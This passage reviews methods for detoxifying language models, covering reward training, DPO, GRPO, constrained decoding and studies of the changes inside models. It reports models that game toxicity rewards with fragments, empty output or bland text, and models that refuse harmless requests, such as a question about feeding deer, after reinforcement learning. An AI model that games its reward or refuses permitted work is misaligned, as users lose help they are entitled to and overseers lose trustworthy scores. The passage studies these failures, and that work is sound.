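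Human raters found a real but smaller difference. In paired comparisons, they judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of cases and more toxic in 7%. They saw no difference in the rest, which is expected if only about 3% of the original model's continuations were toxic. On the benchmark prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of cases and more toxic in another 12%, although Quark had the better classifier score.

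A single reward for a whole text doesn't show which part was toxic. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried to solve this by scoring the text with Perspective after every sentence. Each sentence's reward was how much it lowered the toxicity score of the text so far. They trained GPT-2 Large with PPO, allowed up to 48 tokens per continuation, and recorded the highest of four toxicity scores for each prompt. These maxima averaged 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole text, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards.

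With equal penalties and no discounting of later rewards, the sentence rewards and the whole-text reward lead to the same ideal policy. The sentence rewards for a text add up to the starting score minus the final score, which differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. The gap between 0.130 and 0.081 therefore suggests that the whole-text run stopped well short of the ideal policy.

The sentence rewards also harmed the writing less than the whole-text reward did. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, was 9.6 for the original model, 11.8 with the whole-text reward and 9.8 with sentence rewards.

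### Training on pairs: DPO

PPO needs the policy, the baseline model, a reward model and a value model, and it has to generate new text throughout. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only the policy, the baseline model and a fixed set of preference pairs. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the reward:

R(o) = β log(π*(o|p) / π_B(o|p)) + β log Z(p)

Z(p) is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for both continuations in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO then assumes that the probability of preferring o⁺ to o⁻ is σ(R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This assumption is known as the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimises

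−log σ(β log(π(o⁺|p) / π_B(o⁺|p)) − β log(π(o⁻|p) / π_B(o⁻|p)))

averaged over the pairs. For detoxification, o⁺ is the less toxic continuation. The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so it can fall even when both continuations become less likely, as long as the toxic one falls further. The probability they lose then goes to text that appears in neither half of the pair and that nobody has judged.

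DPO lowers toxicity scores. In tests by Weng and colleagues, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 25.4% to 2.6% for GPT-2 Large and from 23% to 6% for Gemma-2B, a later model from Google. The output also became much less varied. The entropy of GPT-2's continuations, a measure of unpredictability, fell by about a quarter, from 52.1 to 39.5. If the risk was even across prompts, only about 1% of GPT-2's continuations were toxic before training, so removing those alone would hardly have changed the entropy.

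Chat models can produce the preference pairs instead of people. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had models do this by self-correction. Each model first compiled a list of words and phrases that it classified as signs of toxicity in its own writing. When one of these appeared in later text, the model checked the sentence and rewrote it if necessary. The original and the rewrite formed a preference pair for DPO.

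With prompts from ToxiGen, the share of responses that Perspective rated toxic fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With DPO on ParaDetox, a data set of pairs compiled by hand, the shares fell to 27.8% and 16.3%. Both models had already been through their developers' alignment training. Perspective tends to miss the veiled hostility typical of ToxiGen, so the remaining toxicity may well be higher than these figures.

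Some researchers doubt that changing a model's output probabilities is enough. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of pairs to remove the internal features that distinguish toxic text. It reports that this method resists attempts to restore the toxicity with light fine-tuning better than earlier methods do.

### Comparing within a group: GRPO

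Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *LambdaPO* (2026) describes as a version of PPO without a value model, estimates the expected reward from a group of samples. The policy generates several continuations of the same prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each continuation's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The rest of the method resembles PPO, including the limit on each update and, often, a KL penalty.

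*Text Detoxification* (2025) applies GRPO to rewriting, where the model receives a toxic sentence and must produce a clean one with the same meaning. The reward combines a detoxification score with a measure of similarity to the original sentence. Without the similarity measure, any harmless sentence would receive the full reward. Continuation experiments usually have no such check because there is no original to compare with, so only the KL penalty keeps the text close to ordinary language.

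Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the model is already mostly clean. Suppose four continuations score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The toxic one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58 each, which is reasonable. If the next four score 0.991, 0.992, 0.993 and 0.994, the best gets an advantage of 1.34, more than twice that of a clean continuation in the first group. The differences between those four scores are probably classifier noise, but GRPO turns them into a strong training signal unless the developers change the scaling.

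### Detoxifying six small models

Bou and colleagues applied the standard recipe to six current, openly available small models: Pythia with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, SmolLM with 135 million and 360 million, and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, and the s-nlp group's RoBERTa classifier supplied the reward. The policy wrote about 20 tokens for each prompt. PPO then updated it while controlling its KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model.

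The set-up treats a whole continuation as one decision with one reward, so the reward doesn't identify which part was toxic. This is less of a handicap with 20 tokens than with longer texts, because there are fewer places the toxic part could be. The 20-token limit also means that anything a model would have written after the cut-off could not affect its training.

Toxicity rates on the high-risk prompts started between 12% and 26%. Most of the drop came in the first 20 to 40 epochs (rounds of training), and most models had reached 2% or below by epochs 80 to 100. Average reward rose and then levelled off, and rewards became more uniform. The KL divergence grew and then stabilised in most runs, as expected from the objective.

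Pythia-70M, the smallest model, reached nearly 0% toxicity early, but its divergence from the baseline rose far more than that of the other models. Bou and colleagues suspect that it shifted too far. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic output, removing all the toxic output of a model that is toxic 26% of the time would take a divergence of only about 0.3. A much larger divergence would mean that the model's harmless writing had changed as well. The researchers read samples and judged them coherent and faithful to the prompts, but they give no figure for this check.

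The same classifier supplied the reward and produced the toxicity percentages. The curves show that PPO optimised the reward on five of the six models without runaway drift, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would judge the text.

### Lower toxicity without reinforcement learning

A model's toxicity score can also fall without any change to its weights. In constrained decoding, a second program adjusts the probabilities of the next token as the model writes. Weng and colleagues' TRACE multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance that the finished text will be non-toxic. It makes this estimate with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of language that can account for all possible endings at once.

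Multiplying the baseline's probabilities by the chance of being non-toxic gives exactly the ideal policy for reinforcement learning when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of that chance. PPO adjusts the model's weights towards this policy, whereas TRACE approximates it as the model generates text, which adds about 10% to computing time. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LTLA, a version that improves the estimate by giving the simpler model access to the language model's representation of the text so far.

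The results below are all for GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. Diversity is the number of distinct two-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | Source | Toxicity probability, before and after | Diversity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Lu and colleagues | 52.0% → 4.4% | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Quark | Lu and colleagues | 52.0% → 3.5% | 0.85 → 0.80 |
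| DPO | Weng and colleagues | 25.4% → 2.6% | 0.87 → 0.76 |
| TRACE, strictest setting | Weng and colleagues | 25.4% → 1.6% | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| LTLA | Yidou-Weng and colleagues | 25.4% → 1.5% | 0.87 → 0.85 |

The first two rows can't be compared directly with the others because their starting points differ. Among the last three, constrained decoding matched or beat DPO on toxicity and kept the text more varied. Its text was slightly less fluent than the original model's, with a perplexity of about 30 compared with 26.

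Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts next-token probabilities using the model's internal layers. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, this method gave safe responses more often than DPO when applied to Qwen2-7B (58% against 51%), but less often when applied to an uncensored Llama 2 (51% against 56%). *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) instead adjusts the numerical form of the prompt until the toxicity score of the continuation falls.

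TRACE also shows that a system whose toxicity classifier only weighs individual words can score as well on this benchmark as a model trained on preference pairs, which limits what a low score can show about what a model has learned. The classifier assigns a weight to each token in the vocabulary and multiplies the weights of the tokens in a text. It ignores word order and context, and Weng and colleagues found that it fits Perspective's scores far worse than a neural network does. Even so, without its strictest setting, TRACE reached a toxicity probability of 2.6%, the same as DPO. Its hidden Markov model helps by steering away early from phrases that tend to end in a heavily penalised word, but the penalties themselves still apply to individual words.

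## How a model can satisfy the classifier without being detoxified

A classifier that labels 97% of ordinary text correctly can still be a poor reward, because training changes the text it has to classify. The policy generates many thousands of continuations, which will include some toxic ones that the classifier scores as harmless, and training makes those more common along with the non-toxic ones.

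### A worked example

Suppose the baseline model can continue a prompt only with an insult, a polite reply or a meaningless fragment. The reward is minus the toxicity score, so the formula for the ideal policy multiplies each baseline probability by exp(−score/β) before rescaling.

| Continuation | Toxicity score | Baseline | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.95 | 20% | 9.2% | 0.003% | about 0% |
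| Polite reply | 0.05 | 79% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 37% |
| Meaningless fragment | 0.001 | 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 63% |
| Average toxicity score | | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.049 | 0.019 |

At β = 0.1 the insult has practically disappeared and the model is nearly always polite. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers the average score further, from 0.049 to 0.019, but entirely by replacing polite replies with nonsense.

The polite reply scores 0.05 because classifiers rarely give a real sentence a score of zero. The fragment scores 0.049 lower, which doesn't reflect a difference in civility, but the formula still divides that gap by β. This multiplies the odds of the fragment relative to the polite reply by 1.6 at β = 0.1 and by 134 at β = 0.01. The baseline odds are 79 to 1 in favour of the polite reply, so the fragment becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.011. The KL divergence from the baseline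 provides some warning, since it rises from 0.22 at β = 0.1 to 2.3 at β = 0.01.

In practice, training usually doesn't reach the ideal policy, and it can only reinforce text that the model samples. If a model almost never writes fragments, training may never reinforce them, even though they score well.

### Fragments, repetition and silence

Training without reinforcement learning can also teach a model to write too little or nothing at all. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans a model's training text instead of using a reward. After training on the cleaned text, the model's outputs were shorter on average, and some contained only the end-of-text token. The researchers looked at examples and concluded that the model had not collapsed overall. Still, every empty output counts as a success in a toxicity score, so an evaluation should also report output lengths.

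Perplexity detects fragments such as "a. And" because they are hard for another language model to predict. It is much worse at detecting repetition, because once a sentence has appeared three times, a language model easily predicts the fourth, and perplexity falls. Counting the distinct words or word sequences in each text detects this repetition. A fluent sentence on an unrelated topic passes both checks, so someone also has to judge whether the continuation fits the prompt.

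### Blandness and lost variety

A model can lose most of its range and still write good sentences. If it answers every prompt about a neighbour with the same remark about tomatoes, each continuation looks fine by itself. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) therefore measures the entropy of the words across 2,048 samples, which falls when the samples resemble one another, and the share of distinct words within a sample, which falls when a single text repeats itself.

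That work compared several training objectives that incorporate human preferences. Some reduced variety and others slightly increased repetition, but none caused a serious collapse. Detoxification can therefore reduce variety, but it doesn't have to, although DPO cut the entropy of GPT-2's output by about a quarter in tests by Weng and colleagues.

High diversity does not guarantee quality either, since a random list of words would be extremely diverse. Diversity and perplexity are informative only when read together. In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024), methods that adjust a model's output after training produced varied text, but it had the highest perplexity of any group, meaning that much of it was not fluent. Reinforcement learning methods generally had the lowest toxicity.

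### Refusing harmless requests

A chat model can also satisfy the classifier by refusing, since a polite refusal gets a very low toxicity score whatever the user asked. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines over-refusal as rejecting harmless prompts that superficially resemble toxic ones.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace the refusal of harmless requests to the training examples. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to associate features of those requests with refusal, including some features that are harmless. If most training requests that begin "How do I make" were about weapons, the model could also refuse a question about making soap.

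XSTest, a common test for this, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore examines refusal of safe prompts and compliance with unsafe ones together. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest and labels refusal and harm separately, because a response that doesn't refuse may still not do what the user asked.

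Over-caution can come directly from reinforcement learning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One prompt asked how to put out food for wild deer. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave sensible tips. After training against a standard reward model, it refused to assist with "harmful behavior", brought up substance use and mental health, and then repeatedly advised seeking help and support. When training included a KL penalty, the model still gave feeding tips. Across the study, prompts meant to test harmlessness led to more reward hacking than those meant to test helpfulness, so detoxification may be especially prone to it.

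One remedy is to penalize refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores answers to harmless prompts by averaging the scores of two judges, one for general helpfulness and one for refusals. Its five-point scale runs from a direct answer to a response that refuses even safe related requests, so it also registers partial refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other approaches: training the model to separate harmful from harmless requests more sharply, and adjusting its internal activations after training. According to that paper, neither approach explains well why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless questions.

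### Avoiding people and dialects

When a classifier that overestimates the toxicity of harmless mentions of a minority serves as the reward, the model learns to avoid the subject. If a toxicity reward had the gap of 0.24 that *Lost in Moderation* measured for neutral sentences about gay people, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would reduce the probability of such a sentence relative to the same sentence about a majority group by a factor of 11.

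Two studies from 2021 measured this kind of damage in detail, though neither tested reinforcement learning. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, from DeepMind, applied three methods to a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The first removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training text, keeping only 22% of all documents at the strictest setting. The second filtered the output by drawing up to four continuations and returning one that a separate classifier rated as clean. The third, PPLM, steers a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. With all three combined, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts and from 87% to 8% on toxic ones.

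The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting, oversampling the high-scoring ones. Human ratings of toxicity fell broadly in line with the classifier's, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the continuations that Perspective flagged from the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

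Raters saw little difference in quality. The share of grammatical text changed by at most 4%, and comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt changed by at most 1%. But the strictest training filter raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text. With that filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic.

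Filtering raised the model's loss more on text about some groups than others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. Tweets in African American English were already harder for the model to predict than tweets in white-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

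Toxicity scores that compare groups also need human checks. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones, even after filtering. Human raters, who saw 100 samples per setting, found similar toxicity for the two groups of prompts.

The loss can also change very little even when a model severely avoids mentioning a group. The study proves that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. If a filter discarded three out of four 100-token texts about actresses, the loss on those texts would rise by no more than 0.014 per token, which is easy to overlook beside a loss of 3.4. Counting how often the model mentions each group would reveal the problem.

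*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, output filtering, and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. PPLM made perplexity on harmless tweets 2.1 times as high for tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 times as high for tweets that mentioned minority identities.

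The gap in perplexity between dialects grew as detoxification got stronger. Before any intervention, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, which is extreme, it was almost 400 times as high. Some of the general rise in perplexity probably came from training the methods on news comments and testing them on tweets.

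Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but quality fell more for continuations of African American English prompts, especially in staying on topic. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training labels, because annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse and real abuse often mentions minorities. They expect any method that relies on such labels to have the same problem, which would include reinforcement learning.

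Evidence on reward models partly supports this. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on existing preference data and on machine translations of it into African American Language. Average accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on the translations. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred the answer "1234" when the same question was in African American Language.

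All 17 models also scored the translated answers lower. However, the translations were only moderately natural, and the result did not hold for pairs written by people. On those pairs, nine models scored the dialect version significantly higher and six scored it significantly lower. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

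The obvious response is to change the reward. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a toxicity classifier on several related tasks to reduce its bias against identity terms. They then used it as the reward for training a small GPT-2 with a KL penalty. They report lower toxicity than earlier methods, including on prompts about gender, race and religion, but their automatic scores don't measure how well the model writes about those groups.

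### Insults that the classifier misses

Suppose 20% of a model's continuations are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. If training removed every flagged continuation and changed nothing else, the measured toxicity rate would be zero, but 2.5% of the remaining continuations would still be toxic. The classifier's recall, the share of toxic text it catches, would have fallen from 90% to zero on this model's output.

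A second classifier will detect some of the remaining toxicity. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) repeated its Perspective evaluation with an open classifier and got the same relative results, which makes it less likely that the findings depended on a quirk of one tool. But a second classifier can also have practical limits. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would miss an insult at the end of a long answer.

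Human readers are the better check, provided they read unflagged text. In the example above, someone who read 200 continuations would find about five toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that new evaluations use human labels where possible, or open classifiers with calibrated scores.

### Why measurement gets worse as toxicity falls

At the ToxiGen error rates, most flags can be false when little text is toxic. The table shows how the share of false flags rises as toxicity falls, again assuming a classifier that catches 90% of toxic text and flags 3% of harmless text throughout.

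| Truly toxic | Flagged as toxic | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.4% | 12% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 39% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |

When 1% of continuations are toxic, the classifier correctly flags 90 out of 10,000 and wrongly flags 297, so about 77% of its flags are false. Any further training mostly penalises harmless text, which may be about gay people or written in a minority dialect.

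Researchers can correct for the classifier's known error rates by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. Here that gives (3.87 − 3) / (90 − 3), or 1%. The result is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, and assuming 3.5% instead of 3% would lower the estimate to 0.4%. Training changes both recall and the false-alarm rate, so researchers would need new human labels for the detoxified model's own text.

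### When a higher reward makes the text worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the best-known early measurements of how real quality changes as a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the larger model's score, which they called the gold reward.

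The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the peak loses the entire gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

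Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better results. A larger language model gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence, so in this experiment it did not exploit the proxy faster than a smaller one.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline in gold reward. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing text with a higher proxy reward would still raise the expected gold reward, though by less than the increase in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. Fragments would be that kind of text for a toxicity classifier trained on readers' comments.

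Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain also depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

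Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted closely. The theory assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for a classifier that generalises. Both studies also measured agreement with a larger model rather than toxicity, so they could not detect errors that the larger model shares with the proxy.

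### What the remedies can and cannot do

In the worked example, raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 was enough to keep the fragment rare. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty does little to stop a model from dropping rare subjects. If 1% of a model's continuations mention gay people, removing all of them produces a divergence of only −log(0.99), or 0.01, compared with 0.22 for removing toxic text that makes up a fifth of the output. A run can therefore stay within a sensible KL limit and still remove every mention of a minority from the model's output.

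Early stopping needs a signal other than the reward, which usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. People could rate samples at intervals. Miao and colleagues propose an automatic signal based on InfoRM, a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help predict human preferences. They record where the starting model's responses lie in InfoRM's internal representation, then count how many of the trained model's responses fall far outside that region. The count rose sharply when reward hacking began, with GPT-4 labeling what counted as hacking. The method did not work with a standard reward model's representation.

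Ensembles combine several reward models by averaging their scores or taking the lowest, so a response must do well with all of them. A related method, WARM, averages the models' weights. Miao and colleagues compared these remedies with InfoRM on Llama 2 7B, using GPT-4 to choose the better answer. A lower figure means the remedy did better against InfoRM.

| Training set-up | InfoRM preferred, helpfulness prompts | InfoRM preferred, harmlessness prompts |
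|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 63.6% |
| Standard reward with KL penalty | 64.4% | 34.9% |
| Ensemble, average score | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44.0% | 49.1% |
| WARM | 61.1% | 56.5% |

The KL penalty was the best of these remedies on harmlessness prompts and the worst on helpfulness prompts. The loss in helpfulness varies between models, and on Mistral 7B the penalty slightly improved results on helpfulness prompts too. Ensembles performed more evenly across the two kinds of prompts, but they can't correct an error that all their members share.

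Newer work tries to detect exploitation while it develops. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others. *IR³* (2026) instead infers a reward from the trained model's behaviour, separates the part that reflects hacking, and penalises or limits that part in further training. Both methods depend on telling an exploit from a good answer. For detoxification, that requires examples of politely worded contempt and of responses that needlessly avoid discussing minorities, and a toxicity score alone cannot identify these.

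## What detoxification training changes inside the model

The ideal policy for RLHF only rescales the baseline model's probabilities, so it makes toxic continuations rarer but never impossible. This describes the model's outputs, however, and many different sets of weights could produce the same outputs. Training might erase the mechanisms the model uses to write abuse, or it might leave them in place but less active. The toxicity score falls in both cases, but if training only suppressed the capacity for abuse, it can return when someone later modifies the model or gives it an unusual prompt.

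### Finding toxicity in a network

Current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. The numbers the network computes while processing a text are called its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

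A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of neurons. Given a token's vector x, it adds

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

to that vector. The number mᵢ is the activation of neuron i and depends on x. The value vector vᵢ is part of the weights, and it makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. A neuron whose value vector favours insults promotes them when its activation is positive and discourages them when its activation is negative.

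To find such neurons, researchers often start with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. They run toxic and harmless texts through the model and look for the direction in its activations that best separates the two. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but not that the model uses this information when it writes, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the model's output changes.

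### The first account: toxic neurons that no longer fire

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied these tools to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 feed-forward neurons each. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations for about 560,000 online comments from Jigsaw's data, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of these promoted obscenities, while others promoted words such as "hypocritical" and "coward".

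Subtracting these vectors from GPT-2's activations made its writing less toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extreme toxicity, the model's average Perspective score was 0.453 without this change. Subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the last layer's activations lowered the score to 0.245, and subtracting a single toxic value vector lowered it to 0.305.

The researchers next trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 wrote the harmless continuation in each pair normally. For the toxic one, the researchers used PPLM to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity as measured by the probe. DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 and raised perplexity only from 21.7 to 23.3.

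Training hardly changed the weights. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This included the toxic value vectors, which could still promote the same words, but their neurons' activations had dropped. Tiny changes throughout the earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the vectors reaching these neurons, and the shifted vectors fell outside the region where the neurons fire. Lee and colleagues called this shift an offset and concluded that DPO had bypassed the capacity for toxic text without removing it. They suspected that the changes were so small and widely spread because training penalized moving away from the original model.

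Some of the trained model's word rankings also show that it kept the capacity to produce toxic text. Given the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", GPT-2's most likely next word was an obscenity. After DPO, the same obscenity ranked third, behind "it" and "herself". Lee and colleagues confirmed that the capacity had survived by returning the trained model to its original level of toxicity.

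### How much the toxic neurons explain

Quieting the toxic neurons explains only about a fifth of DPO's reduction in toxicity, even if those neurons can produce abuse. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, tested this on the same model with activation patching. They ran the original GPT-2 but set the activations of the 128 toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.404, compared with about 0.208 after full DPO. Switching the neurons off completely did not reduce toxicity any further.

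The exact share depends on the method. When the researchers instead added up how far each neuron's contribution had moved along the probe direction, the toxic neurons whose activations had dropped accounted for 4.9% of the change. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, also used projections onto a probe but reported 31.8%. In all the estimates, toxic neurons explain less than a third of the reduction, but the estimates vary too much to support a more precise claim.

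In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) patched the 256 most toxic neurons in each of four models. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

To find the rest, they looked at every neuron whose contribution had moved away from toxicity during DPO. They grouped these neurons by whether the value vector pointed towards or away from the probe direction and whether the activation before training was positive or negative. A neuron that points away from toxicity but has a negative activation adds a little toxicity, so bringing its activation closer to zero during DPO reduces toxicity. The table shows Detoxify toxicity scores as the researchers patched one group after another.

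| Neurons set to their values after DPO | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Pointing towards toxicity, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| + pointing away, negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| + pointing towards, negative activation | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| + pointing away, positive activation | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
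| Full DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The first two groups reproduce 98% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 12% in Llama. A group's share also depends on the order in which the researchers added it, so the rows don't measure four separate causes. Together the groups contain every neuron that moved away from toxicity, between 52% and 58% of all feed-forward neurons. This is good evidence that the change is widespread, but weaker evidence that the four groups are distinct mechanisms. DPO moved the remaining neurons slightly towards toxicity. Patching leaves those out, which probably explains why it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models.

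Yang and colleagues then imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity according to the probe. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity score in all four models, although the text overlapped slightly less with real Wikipedia sentences than before.

In both accounts, the weights barely change, the toxic value vectors remain, and many small shifts together lower toxicity. The accounts differ on how the shifts do this. In Lee and colleagues' account, they mainly keep a small set of toxic neurons from firing. Yang and colleagues later found that most of the reduction comes directly from small changes in the output of about half the neurons, very few of which promote toxic words by themselves. Their account fits the patching results better, especially in the larger models.

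### Can the capacity be removed?

*Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, as expected if toxicity is spread across many neurons. The remaining vectors can combine to produce toxic words, and some apparently harmless ones promote obscenities when their activations are negative.

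Duan and colleagues' method, GLOSS, therefore targets a set of directions that many layers share. It compares activations on toxic and harmless sentences to find candidate directions, keeps those most associated with toxic words, and edits the feed-forward weights to remove those directions from the layers' output. They report lower toxicity than with DPO across six models, with general abilities intact.

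GLOSS comes closer to removal than DPO does, but what it removes depends on how the researchers identify toxicity. Standard GLOSS ranks directions by how many of their top words appear on a list of bad words, though the researchers note that a classifier could replace the list. With the list, the method could in principle make a model unable to swear but still able to express contempt politely.

### Steering features and attention heads

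Other researchers skip preference training and adjust a model's internal components as it generates text. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Single features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. To find features related to toxicity, the researchers fed in a string of profane and derogatory terms, noted which features activated, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand.

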